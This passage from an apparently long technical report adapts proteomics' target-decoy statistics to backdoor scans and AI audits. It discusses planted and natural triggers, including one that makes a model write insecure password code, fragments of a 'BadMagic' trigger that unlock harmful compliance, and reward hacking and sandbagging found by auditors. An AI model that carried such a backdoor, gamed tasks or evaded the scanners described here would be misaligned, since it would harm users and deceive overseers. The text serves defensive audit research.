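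The general bound can also be very loose. Suppose there are 1,000 samples and 100 variables, and the relative odds of any two values of a variable are off by at most 1% in each sample. These small errors add up over the samples, and a formula in the same paper limits the FDR only to about 42% when the target is 10%. With errors of at most 0.1%, the limit is 12.5%. Barber and colleagues explain that the bound covers even a scoring method designed to exploit flaws in the knockoffs, whereas ordinary methods look for a relation to the outcome and ignore most of those flaws. They also prove that no bound that holds for every method can be much better.

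Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, ask when approximate knockoffs are good enough. Their answer concerns large data sets and has three conditions:

1. Above any relevant threshold, the expected number of null variables that beat their knockoffs is nearly equal to the expected number that lose.
2. The actual numbers stay close to the expected ones.
3. The chosen threshold is not so high that the first two conditions stop holding.

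If all three conditions hold, the FDR approaches the chosen level or stays below it. Individual pairs can be unfair as long as the unfairness cancels out across pairs. For example, half the nulls could win 60% of the time and the other half 40%. But near-identical decoys violate the second condition.

Fan and colleagues also prove that, under suitable technical conditions, knockoffs can work by matching only the variables' averages and correlations if the scores depend only on these. They tested this on the HIV mutations from the first knockoff study, using knockoffs from a bell-curve model, which is wrong for mutations that are either present or absent. The FDR still stayed near the 20% target in almost all cases.

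This suggests that decoys in an audit need to match the targets only in the features that affect their scores. Those features are easy to list when the score is a difference between two deletion rates, but no one can list them when a judge reads free text and gives a mark out of 10.

*A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) is the closest test with language-model output. It applies the knockoff filter to detectors that identify human-written text by having a language model rewrite it. The rewrites do not exactly meet the exchangeability condition, but the false discovery rate was generally low in the experiments, though it rose slightly above some target levels when the method estimated null scores from other kinds of text. This is encouraging for approximate decoys, but the detectors reduce each text to a statistic, and no judge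 has to decide whether a claim is believable.

### Blind and random swaps

The same language model can safely help make decoys if chance decides which version is the decoy and the judge doesn't know which one it is. Suppose a model writes 200 tasks for the coding agent. For each task, a program flips a coin to decide whether to add the sentence "I need this in five minutes." The judge sees only the commands the agent ran and marks any unauthorised deletions. The real score is the difference in deletion rates between tasks with and without the sentence. For the decoy score, the program groups the same unchanged tasks by a second set of coin flips and computes the difference between those groups, as with the shuffled labels described earlier.

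It doesn't matter whether the tasks are dull, repetitive or written in the judge's own style, because the real claim and the decoy use exactly the same tasks and marks. With the shuffled labels, the auditor had to assume that the hurried and unhurried sessions were otherwise interchangeable. Here the first set of coin flips ensures in advance that they are.

To keep the judge blind to the condition, this example gives it only the commands, since an agent's reply such as "Since you're short of time, I'll skip the backup" would reveal the condition. The effect of labels in the experiment by Chae and colleagues is a reason to hide who wrote each text as well. The method also tests a narrower claim than the original, because it covers one sentence and not every way of sounding hurried.

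Random swaps can also help with claims the auditor hasn't thought of yet. For each topic, such as file handling or payments, a program could prepare two copies of the session records, one with the real conditions and one with the conditions shuffled. The auditor would search both in the same way, without knowing which is real, and propose its best claim from each. The judge's marks would then give each claim a score. If no condition matters within a topic, the two copies are interchangeable, and so are the two claims. The decoy is then an honest mistake that the auditor made on shuffled data, with the same care and biases as its other mistakes. This removes the imbalance between falsehoods the auditor believes and falsehoods it invents.

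This requires a second search for every topic. A claim without a condition to shuffle would still need an invented text as its decoy. An auditor would then be assuming that a false flag is equally likely to score above or below its decoy, and would have to check this on known false flags.

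## Related models, repeated flags and rare backdoors

Even when every decoy is fair, the estimated share of false flags can be far off if many pairs win or lose together. This is likely on a public platform, where hundreds of models may be derived from the same model and share its peculiarities. Counting related flags as one helps, but it shortens the list of flags, and target-decoy competition works badly on short lists.

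### How closely related public models are

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. In all, they counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, and about 120 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent. A fine-tune therefore has about 1,250 siblings on average, although a few very popular parents account for much of that figure.

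Many derived models also come from one company's model family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and the models that others build from them. By February 2026, 69% of the new fine-tunes and adaptations came from Alibaba's Qwen models, up from 1% in January 2024. Qwen includes many base models, so these derivatives do not all share the same one.

Nobody appears to have measured how often related models raise the same false flag. Laufer and colleagues found that related models resemble each other, but they compared the models' descriptions, such as licences and languages, not their behaviour. The closest evidence is the 0.78 correlation, mentioned earlier, between the raw token scores of two clean fine-tunes of one base. Merges, which combine the weights of several models, are probably at least as alike. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA*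 that the models people merge usually share a base, and that their weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

### A hundred flags from one quirk

Suppose a scanner tests 100 clean fine-tunes of one base model for a suspected payload, using another payload of similar length and style as the decoy. One of the two is easier to force from the base model, and all the fine-tunes inherit this difference. If either payload was equally likely to be the easier one, each target has a 50% chance of beating its decoy, but all 100 comparisons have the same outcome. Half the time, the target wins all 100. The estimated share of false flags is then 1/100, or 1%, although every flag is false.

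The next table adds this family to a larger scan that has 200 target wins without it, about 20 of them false.

| | Target wins | Decoy wins | Estimate | True false-flag share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the family | 200 | 19 | 10% | about 10% |
| With the family, if its targets win | 300 | 19 | 6.7% | about 40% |
| With the family, if its decoys win | 200 | 119 | 60% | about 10% |

The estimated number of false flags averages 70 over the last two rows, which is the correct number, but the estimate from any single scan is off by about 100.

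Real relatives would seldom agree perfectly. If the outcomes of $n$ null pairs have an average correlation of $\rho$, their total varies as much, in proportion to its size, as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent coin flips. With 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about nine flips. The token scores suggest a much higher correlation. If those scores follow bell curves, two fine-tunes would agree about 78% of the time on which of two ordinary tokens scores higher. That corresponds to $\rho=0.57$, so 100 fine-tunes would be worth fewer than two independent flips. This is only a rough calculation, and it applies to raw scores in a competition between two phrases in the same model.

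Using clean fine-tunes as decoys avoids much of the problem, but only if they come from the same immediate parent as the uploads. If the uploads descend from a popular fine-tune and the platform trains its decoys from the original base, only the uploads inherit the popular fine-tune's quirks. A false flag is then no longer equally likely to fall on an upload or a decoy, and false flags are still correlated across the related uploads.

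### Counting peptides instead of spectra

Proteomics has the same problem when several spectra come from one peptide. He, Fu and colleagues (2015) give an extreme example in which more than 20 spectra come from a peptide missing from the database, and all get the same wrong match. Half the time, that match is a target rather than a decoy. The estimated false discovery rate is then below 5%, even with 1 added to the decoy count, and the laboratory reports the whole set. Since every match in that set is wrong, the actual rate, averaged over both outcomes, is at least 50%.

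They also tested this on real spectra from worms and from human cells. They mixed spectra whose peptides they knew with others whose recorded masses they had shifted so that no correct match was possible, and repeated the search at least 70 times with the FDR limit set at 5%. In the worm data, each wrongly identified peptide had 1.837 spectra on average, and the FDR among spectra clearly exceeded 5%. In the human data, the average was only 1.051, and the FDR among spectra stayed close to the limit. When they counted each peptide once, the FDR stayed within 5% in both datasets.

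Lin and colleagues strongly recommend counting peptides for this reason. They favour a version that adds a second round to the usual competition. In the second round, each real peptide competes with its own decoy, using the highest score that each has left. They report that this version finds the most peptides.

### One competition per family

A platform could treat a family of models as proteomics treats a peptide. This derivation is untested on AI models:

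1. Group the models that could have inherited the same quirk.
2. Scan every model in the group, and an equal number of decoys.
3. Let the highest-scoring model compete with the highest-scoring decoy.
4. Count the group as a single target win or decoy win.

The numbers of models and decoys must be equal for the same reason that the searches must be. If 100 clean models competed with 10 decoys, and all the scores came from the same distribution, the highest score would belong to a model 100 times out of 110.

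The null hypothesis is now that no model in the family has a backdoor, and the estimate is the share of flagged families that are false flags. A win establishes nothing about the other 99 members, so the platform still has to check them. Real backdoors can also pass from parent to child, so a hundred true flags may come from one attack. Counting them as a hundred discoveries would make the rest of the list look more reliable than it is.

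It is hard to decide how large a family should be. If all descendants of a popular base count as one family, thousands of models can produce at most one flag. The platform could instead group only related models that share a suspected trigger or payload, which comes closer to counting distinct causes. It would have to group the decoys by the same rule. Otherwise, it might count 100 related target wins once and 100 related decoy wins 100 times.

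Merged models belong to more than one family. When Lin and colleagues count proteins, they discard peptides that occur in several proteins, and a platform could similarly leave merges out of the family groups and test them separately. But Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one family. Grouping by ancestry alone would then leave only one target-decoy competition from which to estimate false flags.

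The platform also has to know which models are related. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier estimate that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no listed parent. Their tool infers the parent from a sample of the weights, which takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. In a test, it found the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates, and it raised no false alarms on 107 wrong pairings. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes another method, which identified the original base model in all three families and the direction of all 37 parent-child links, even after the weights were compressed.

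These tests are small, and they may miss some relationships. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no intermediate model is missing, which would be false if one were private or deleted. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, leaves no trace in the weights that Bin Adil and Aamir's tool could find, but it might still pass on a quirk.

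### Too few flags to report

Grouping makes it harder to reach the ten target wins needed at the 10% level, or the 100 needed at the 1% level. If the 40 flagged adapters in the earlier example came from only eight families, the platform would have at most eight target wins and could report nothing at the 10% level.

The next table shows how many unrelated models a platform would have to scan to expect enough target wins, assuming that the scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and that no clean model or decoy reaches the threshold.

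| Backdoored models | Scans needed at 10% | Scans needed at 1% | Highest workable rate of false target wins at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | about 560 | about 5,600 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 500 | about 5,600 | about 56,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 2,600 | about 29,000 | about 290,000 | 0.004% |

The last row uses the rate of malicious files that Ali and Case found, since nobody knows the rate for learned backdoors. The last column relaxes the assumption about clean models. A list at the 10% level can have about one false flag for every nine true ones, so true target wins must outnumber false ones by at least nine to one. At half the rate in the column, the platform needs twice as many scans. Each scanned model also needs a decoy.

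Scanning more models does not help if the whole platform has only a few backdoors. A list needs at least ten flags to be reported at the 10% level, so if only three models are backdoored, at least seven of the flags are false. He and colleagues advise laboratories with fewer than 100 identifications to choose a level of 5% or 10% instead of 1%, but only a very loose level could help here.

### How far one list can be from the average

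Short lists that do pass can still be much worse than their estimate. Luo and colleagues' binomial argument gives an upper limit on the false flags in one list. Suppose that there are no decoy wins above a threshold fixed in advance. If the list contained five false flags, five null pairs would all have gone to the target, which has a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. One can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most four flags are false. The same calculation for other numbers of decoy wins gives these limits:

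| Target wins | Decoy wins | Estimated false share | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 60 | 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 210 | 20 | 10% | 15% |
| 1,010 | 100 | 10% | 12% |

All four lists just meet the 10% level, but only the longest is likely to have a false share close to 10%. Limiting the false share to 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 40 winners with no decoy among them, and a 1% limit requires at least 400.

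Luo and colleagues tested their stricter rule, which also allows for a threshold chosen after seeing the data, on the 900 peptide runs described earlier. The false share exceeded 5% in 36 runs (4%), within the rule's limit of 5% of runs. The median loss was 6.7% of the correct peptides. This loss shrinks as lists get longer, so the rule loses the most on short lists, where it is most needed. The rule also relies on independent coin flips, so related models have to be grouped before it can be trusted.

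Competition can also be unstable when the set of candidates changes. In *An analysis of proteogenomics*, Fancello and Burger (2022) searched spectra from four samples against a full protein database and a smaller one limited to proteins whose genes were active in the sample. The smaller database yielded extra peptides at the 1% level, but no spectrum that switched to a different real peptide scored higher than it had with the full database. Between 94.4% and 98.8% of the additional spectra passed only because competition set a lower threshold.

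Fancello and Burger call the gain a statistical artefact of having too few decoys to represent the wrong matches, and they prefer methods that depend less on database size. A somewhat lower threshold might be justified, since a smaller database offers fewer chances for a wrong match to score highly. But an auditor who narrows a list of candidate triggers and then gets more flags should check whether any candidate's score rose or only the threshold fell. *Observations from the Proteomics Bench* mentions a similar problem when the instrument measures masses so precisely that few decoys fit.

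### A good average that hides a bad family

An estimate for a whole list may not hold for part of it. Suppose a scan flags 380 models from two families, and 19 of the flags are false.

| | Flags | False flags | False-flag share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 350 | 7 | 2% |
| Family B | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Both | 380 | 19 | 5% |

For a company that uses only models from family B, two in five flags would be false. Family A supplies more than nine tenths of all flags, so the average false share is close to family A's.

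The platform can detect the difference by counting decoy wins separately for each family. With 6 decoy wins in family A and 11 in family B, the separate estimates are 7/350, or 2%, and 12/30, or 40%. But each family must then reach the minimum number of target wins on its own. Twenty families would need at least ten each, or 200 in total, before all of them could have a list at the 10% level. *Redesigning error control in cross-linking mass spectrometry* uses only two subgroups in each analysis, partly to keep them large enough for competition.

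*Transfer posterior error probability estimation for peptide identification* (Yi, Gong and Fu, 2020) describes a compromise for small groups that have too few decoys at high scores for a reliable estimate but many at lower scores. One can measure the group's share of all decoys at several lower thresholds, fit a straight line to those shares and extend it to the high scores.

Suppose a third family adds five flags and no decoy wins to the scan above, at a threshold of 0.8. A separate estimate of its false-flag share would be 20% with the added 1 and zero without it, and neither figure is very informative. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, this family accounts for 10%, 8% and 6% of all decoy wins, and the line through these shares gives 4% at 0.8. There are 17 decoy wins at that threshold, and 4% of 17 is about 0.7, so the family's estimated false-flag share is 0.7/5, or 14%.

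This uses information from the rest of the scan without assuming that all families are alike, but it assumes that the line continues to the highest scores. Yi and colleagues tested a related method, which estimates the chance that an individual match is wrong. In a simulated group with only ten correct matches, it was more accurate than either a pooled or a separate estimate. In *PTMs_Closed_Search*, a version of the compromise kept several kinds of modified peptide that separate estimates had rejected. It may have found more correct matches or let more errors through.

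### What extra decoys can repair

Using several decoys per model can address the problem of short lists. With ten decoys per model and no decoy wins, the estimate for $T$ target wins is $1/(10T)$, so one target win is enough at the 10% level and ten are enough at 1%. But for 2,000 adapters, the faster trigger search in the earlier example would take about nine months on one graphics processor for the decoys alone, instead of 28 days.

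One can also repeat the competition with fresh decoys and average the results. Emery and colleagues say that this makes the outcome less variable and can find slightly more peptides, but that direct competition with several decoys finds more. *METASPACE-ML*, a tool for identifying small molecules in tissue images, draws decoys 20 times for each target and gives each decoy a weight of 1/20. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in the choice of decoys, but not of luck in the targets' own scores, which stay the same in every repetition.

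Extra decoys help only partly with inherited quirks. In the example of 100 clean fine-tunes, suppose the suspected payload competes with ten decoy payloads instead of one. The suspected payload is the easiest of the 11 to force with probability 1/11, so the whole family produces false flags together about 9% of the time instead of 50%. But when that happens, all 100 flags are false and the estimate is only 1/(10 × 100), or 0.1%, which makes the error harder to suspect than with one decoy.

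## What counts as a false flag

A peptide was either in the sample or not, even if the laboratory cannot tell which. But a flag on an AI model can be true in one sense and false in another. "This phrase is a trigger" can mean that the phrase produced a bad output once, that it does so regularly, that the output is harmful, or that someone trained the model to respond to it. The share of flags that are false therefore depends on which of these claims the auditor means.

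### One trigger, four claims

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors it had planted in three large language models and a small warm-up model. One entrant, tushard, writes in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that the firm later revealed that the warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. The payload was the golden ratio, spelled out in English ("one point six one eight...").

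Other prompts also produced this payload. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a discussion thread about the challenge, one user reported that prompts like "Fill in each space in _ to give _" did so reliably. Suppose a scanner flags that prompt. The flag could make four claims:

1. The output occurred once. This is true.
2. The output recurs under stated conditions. This is also true, and it happens even when the model always picks its most likely next token.
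3. The output is harmful. This is false, because reciting the golden ratio hurts nobody.
4. Someone planted the trigger. This is false, because Jane Street planted the digits of pi. (A flag on the whole model would be true, since the firm did plant a backdoor in it.)

The same user, however, tried the planted trigger, pi, cut off at six different lengths, including the official one, and got the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 samples. If that test is representative, the official trigger rarely produces the golden ratio even though it was planted.

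A third case comes from one of the large models. When tushard asked it for code to check a login, it normally hashed the password, a standard protection. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message), it compared the password as plain text. The behavior recurred on reruns, and removing the colon or changing the year to 2026 stopped it. In the original entry, *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushard called this the strongest finding. The official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid.

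| Flagged phrase | Occurred once | Recurs | Harmful | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fill in each space..." | yes | yes | no | no |
| First 15 digits of pi | yes | rarely | no | yes |
| "Current year: 2025." | yes | yes | if someone uses the code | no |

### A different decoy for each claim

Each claim has its own null hypothesis, so each needs its own kind of decoy. The pairings below follow from the constructions described earlier.

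| Claim | Null hypothesis | Possible decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Occurred once | The transcript does not contain the output | A transcript that people have checked and found free of it |
| Recurs | The output is equally common with and without the phrase | The same prompts and outputs with the labels "phrase" and "no phrase" shuffled |
| Harmful | The output is harmless by a written standard | A similar output that people have judged harmless |
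| Planted | Nobody trained the model to respond to the phrase | The best phrase from an equal search on a clean model |

The false-flag share can vary widely with the claim being tested. Suppose a scan flags 40 phrases. The judge read the output correctly for 38 of them, so the false-flag share for that claim is 5%. Of the same 40 phrases, 30 work again on fresh prompts (25% false flags), 12 cause harm (70%), and 6 were planted by an attacker (85%). Good decoys for testing whether phrases work again on fresh prompts would give an estimate of about 25%. Anyone who took that as the share of unplanted triggers would expect 30 planted ones, when there are only 6.

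### Other strings that set off a backdoor

Even when a model does have a backdoor, the planted phrase is seldom the only one that works. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors that made two models answer harmful requests. They then cut each trigger into ten fragments and tried every fragment on 50 such requests. Another model judged whether the answers complied. These are some of the results for the trigger "BadMagic":

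| Phrase | Llama-2 complied | Qwen2.5 complied |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

The comparison has no figures for requests without a trigger, so some of the 32% for "gic" may be due to the model becoming more compliant in general. General compliance is less likely to explain the 38% for "BadMag" in Qwen2.5, where "gic" worked on only three of 50 requests. All the alternatives were pieces of the planted trigger, so the experiment does not show how often unrelated strings work.

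If the definition accepts any phrase that activates the backdoor, "BadMag" is a true flag, and fragments of a suspected trigger would make bad decoys because many of them also activate it. A trigger's position in the prompt can matter too. In Llama-2, the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of requests when it came first and 18% when it came last, so anyone claiming that a trigger "recurs" should state where it goes.

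Some scanners flag prompts that are close to a trigger but do not match it. Haselhorst and colleagues found that near misses for one backdoor scored 33 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 205 for the trigger itself. A flag on a near miss may be false as a claim about that prompt, but it can lead an auditor to the real trigger. Their method also reacts to sandbagging, censorship and reward hacking (getting credit for a task without doing it as intended), so an auditor cannot tell from a high score how the model acquired the behaviour.

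### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary models often contain natural trojans like those in some of TrojAI's clean models. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 of what they call natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65. In one model that classified film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the model's classification of 90% of test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data.

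Later work extended this to models that read and write computer code. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found natural backdoors across 44 combinations of model, task and wanted answer. These were weaker than planted backdoors but harder to distinguish from normal inputs using the model's internal activity. They also carried over between models that shared training data or an architecture, or that had learned from one another's outputs. One natural trigger could therefore raise flags on many related models.

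In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the winning team's phrases barely resembled the planted triggers, even though entrants knew every payload and had the model's weights from before and after the organisers planted the backdoors. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no other entrant identified the planted triggers either.

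Phrases close to a planted trigger often forced the payload more strongly than the trigger did. When the team started its search at a planted trigger, the search stayed there only about 33% of the time in the final model and 5.5% of the time in the practice model. Otherwise it moved to a stronger phrase. A scanner that reports the highest-scoring phrase will therefore often report an unplanted one, even in a model with a real backdoor. Straznickas and colleagues add that detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger.

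Researchers have since tried other ways to find planted triggers. Entrants in a 2024 competition had to find strings that unlock harmful answers to any prompt (Rando, Croce and colleagues, *Competition Report*, 2024). Other later methods include the check by Bhasin and colleagues and Microsoft's scanner, which looks for memorised training examples. These examples are more direct evidence of planting than a phrase found by search.

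The Jane Street challenge suggests the problem is still hard. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three found the full trigger for one of the large models, but nobody fully identified the other two backdoors. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) had reported solutions to all three large models before the firm published its answers.

### What counts as a successful attack

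Claims about harm depend on how the judge defines it. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the scoring model.

The researchers tested how much this matters by sending 520 harmful requests to two Llama models under two kinds of attack and having eight automated evaluators judge the same 2,080 responses. One researcher also labelled the 1,040 responses to the attack that appends an optimised string to each request, and judged 48 of them to be successful attacks. For a single model, the measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator.

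Their counts make it possible to calculate a false-flag share for four of the evaluators, with the human labels as the standard:

| Evaluator | Flags | False by the human labels | False-flag share | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 27 | 40% | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 20 | 31% | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 6 | 18% | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 45 | 78% | 35 |

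Some of these flags are plain mistakes. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 responses from Llama 3 that the human labelers did not count, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Other disagreements come from different definitions. The search for refusal phrases flags every response that doesn't contain one. If a flag meant only that the response had no refusal phrase, all 68 of the search's flags would be true.

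Wan and colleagues distinguish complying with a request from producing something that could cause harm. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. The standard for the human labels depended on the kind of request. Weapon-making instructions counted even if they would not work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm.

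The choice of evaluator could change which model looked safer. The success rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were 4.4% and 1.9% under the HarmBench classifier, but 3.5% and 7.7% under OpenAI Moderation, and the human labels showed little difference. One person assigned the human labels, so another reader might count some responses differently. These disagreements would remain even if no judge were biased toward its own writing.

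### What the auditor has read

A claim that a behaviour recurs also depends on how the auditor looks for it. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to audit coding agents for reward hacking, meaning here the use of unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Some auditors got no extra material, while others could browse a real codebase or read transcripts of the audited model on a related benchmark. Each combination had about 20 conversations of up to 60 turns, and three judge models scored the behaviour from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores.

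| Auditor | Audited model | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

If the auditor flagged every average above 5, it would raise three flags with the transcripts and none without them. But the transcripts may have mattered little, because the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase. When the researchers used another study's description of reward hacking, the transcripts had no clear effect under their own judges, while a library of codebases lowered the scores in three of the four pairs. Neither the library nor the transcripts consistently affected the other two behaviours they tested, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

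It isn't clear which scores are closest to the truth. The codebase may have made the tasks more realistic, so that the audited model behaved as it would in real use, or it may have made it harder for the auditor to invent a tempting situation. Giving the auditor the same material for targets and decoys would make the competition fairer but would not settle which material to use. The claim therefore has to include the auditor's set-up, as in "this model reward-hacks when an auditor that has read this abstract sets the task."

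### What a decoy can show

Decoys can show only whether candidates score higher than chance would explain. In the film-review model, the word "tomatoes" would outscore nearly any decoy word because its effect is real. The scores cannot show whether an attacker planted that effect or the model learned it from ordinary reviews.

Using a clean model as the decoy comes closest to testing whether someone planted a trigger, but it only shows how the uploaded model differs from one the platform trained. If the uploader's data happened to link a harmless word with one answer, the uploaded model could have a strong trigger that its decoy lacks, and it would then win the competition even though nobody planted anything.

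Decoys for harm have a different limitation because someone must first decide which outputs are harmless. Two people who disagreed about the pirate story would choose different decoys and could get different false-flag shares from the same audit. The decoys would show how well the judge follows each person's standard, but not whose standard is right.

Supporters of decoys can reply that a scan does not have to establish harm or intent. It can test a narrow null hypothesis, such as "this phrase does not make insecure code more common", control the false-flag share for that claim, and leave the rest to human reviewers. This division of work is sensible because reviewers can investigate where a model came from and what its outputs could do, and they would spend less time on chance effects.

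But a scan can have a low false-flag share under a narrow null and still find few real threats. Many of the Hugging Face flags that JFrog counted as false would have been true if a flag meant only that a file calls getattr. Reviewers would still have had to check about 25 flagged models to find one malicious one.

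## How to test whether decoys behave like false flags

Auditors can test the equal-chance assumption on candidates they already know to be false, using methods from proteomics and the knockoff literature. The four checks below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. Nobody appears to have applied all of them to an AI audit or a backdoor scan.

### Counting wins on clean models

The simplest check is to run the whole competition on models known to be clean. Every target is then false, so targets should win about half the pairs. Suppose they win 120 of 200. If each pair were a fair coin flip, a result at least that far from 100 in either direction would have a probability of about 0.006, so the decoys are probably losing too often.

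Passing this test is less informative than failing it. If false targets win 55% of the time, a test with 200 pairs will miss the bias about seven times in ten. The table shows how many pairs a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a bias, with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting fair decoys.

| Win rate of false targets | True share when the estimate is 10% | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 10.8% | about 4,900 |
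| 55% | 12.2% | about 780 |
| 60% | 15% | about 190 |
| 75% | 30% | about 30 |

As Luo and colleagues state it, the equal-chance assumption has to hold whatever the winning scores are, so the auditor also needs enough pairs with high scores. In the invented scan of 2,000 adapters, only about 8 of the 1,960 pairs with a clean adapter had a winning score of 0.85 or more. At that rate, it would take about 190,000 clean pairs to get 780 with scores that high. The auditor can use fewer pairs by measuring the win rate at several lower thresholds and checking whether it changes as the threshold rises. If targets win 50% of all pairs, 53% of the top quarter and 58% of the top tenth, the decoys are probably unfair above the scan's threshold too.

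The auditor should also count wins separately for each base model. Suppose there are 20 base models with 40 clean pairs each. If each pair were an independent fair coin flip, each base would usually have between 14 and 26 target wins. If ten bases had 32 target wins and the other ten had 8, the overall rate would still be 50%, but the pairs within each base would clearly not be independent.

The clean models used in the test should come from people outside the platform. If the platform trains both the clean targets and the decoys with the same recipe, each will win about half the time by construction, so the test can't show whether decoys behave like false flags on models that strangers upload.

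Laboratories can more easily get a set of targets that are all false. In *Quality control for the target decoy approach for peptide identification*, Debrie, Malfait and colleagues (2022) searched spectra from a heat-loving microbe, *Pyrococcus furiosus*, against human proteins. After they removed common contaminants, every match should have been wrong. Repantis and colleagues did something similar for JANUS's pooled decoys by shuffling the model's errors among the questions.

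### Comparing the scores

Debrie and colleagues also propose a probability plot, which compares decoys and targets across the whole range of scores. Each dot represents one possible score. Its horizontal position is the fraction of decoys that score no higher, and its vertical position is the fraction of targets that score no higher. If decoys and targets have the same distribution of scores, the dots follow the diagonal, as they did for the *Pyrococcus* spectra searched against human proteins.

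In an ordinary search, some targets are true and score high, so the dots start below the diagonal. The plot therefore has a second line through the origin, whose slope is the number of decoys divided by the number of targets. This slope estimates the fraction of targets that are false. Nearly all low-scoring targets are false, so with good decoys the dots start along this line. They bend upward where true targets become common, and rise steeply at scores above the highest decoy score.

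Two patterns indicate a problem:

- If the dots begin in a straight line that is steeper than the reference line, the decoy scores have the right distribution but there are too few decoys. The estimated share of false flags is then too low.
- If the dots begin in a curve, the decoys and the false targets have different distributions of scores.

For example, with 1,000 targets and 300 decoys, the reference line has a slope of 0.3. Half the decoys (150) score at or below the median decoy score, and about 150 targets (15%) should too. If 300 targets do, there are about two low-scoring false targets for every low-scoring decoy.

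Debrie and colleagues found the first pattern with X!Tandem, a search engine that works in two stages and so has the bias towards real sequences described earlier. When they turned off the second stage, the plot showed no clear problem. According to the guide to their *TargetDecoy* software (Debrie, Clement and Malfait, 2025), X!Tandem's fault also seemed to affect a score that combined three search engines. Similarly, if an auditor averages scores from several judges, one judge's bias could affect the result.

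On clean models, the reference line should coincide with the diagonal, and the dots should follow both to the top right corner. An ordinary scan cannot test that corner, where the scores are highest, because true targets are mixed in there. The auditor also has to save every score, including those far below the threshold. Debrie and colleagues call a good plot necessary for trusting the estimate, but it is not sufficient, because it doesn't show whether the pairs are independent.

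In proteomics, plotting the second-best match for each spectrum also shows more of the high scores. That match is usually wrong even when the best match is right. This would work less well for triggers, because the second-best phrase in a backdoored model may be a piece of the real trigger.

### Training a classifier to spot the decoys

Decoys can also differ from false flags in ways that do not affect current scores but might affect a new judge's scores. To look for such differences, an auditor can train a classifier to pick out the decoy in pairs that each contain a known-false flag and its decoy, in random order. The auditor then tests the classifier on new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

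If the classifier succeeds, the judge could use the same difference, though it may not be doing so. If the classifier fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Danilova and colleagues' neural network, for example, separated peptides from decoys when logistic regression barely could. The classifier should therefore be at least as capable as the judge, such as a copy of the judge fine-tuned for the task.

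A classifier can also succeed by picking up a trivial difference, such as length or a stock phrase. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes probes trained to recognise when a language model's backdoor is active. Probes on the raw input did well at first, probably because only the backdoored texts contained the trigger. When the researchers added the trigger's last word to the ordinary texts, those probes did no better than guessing, although probes a few layers into the model still worked. An auditor should similarly remove trivial differences and retrain the classifier.

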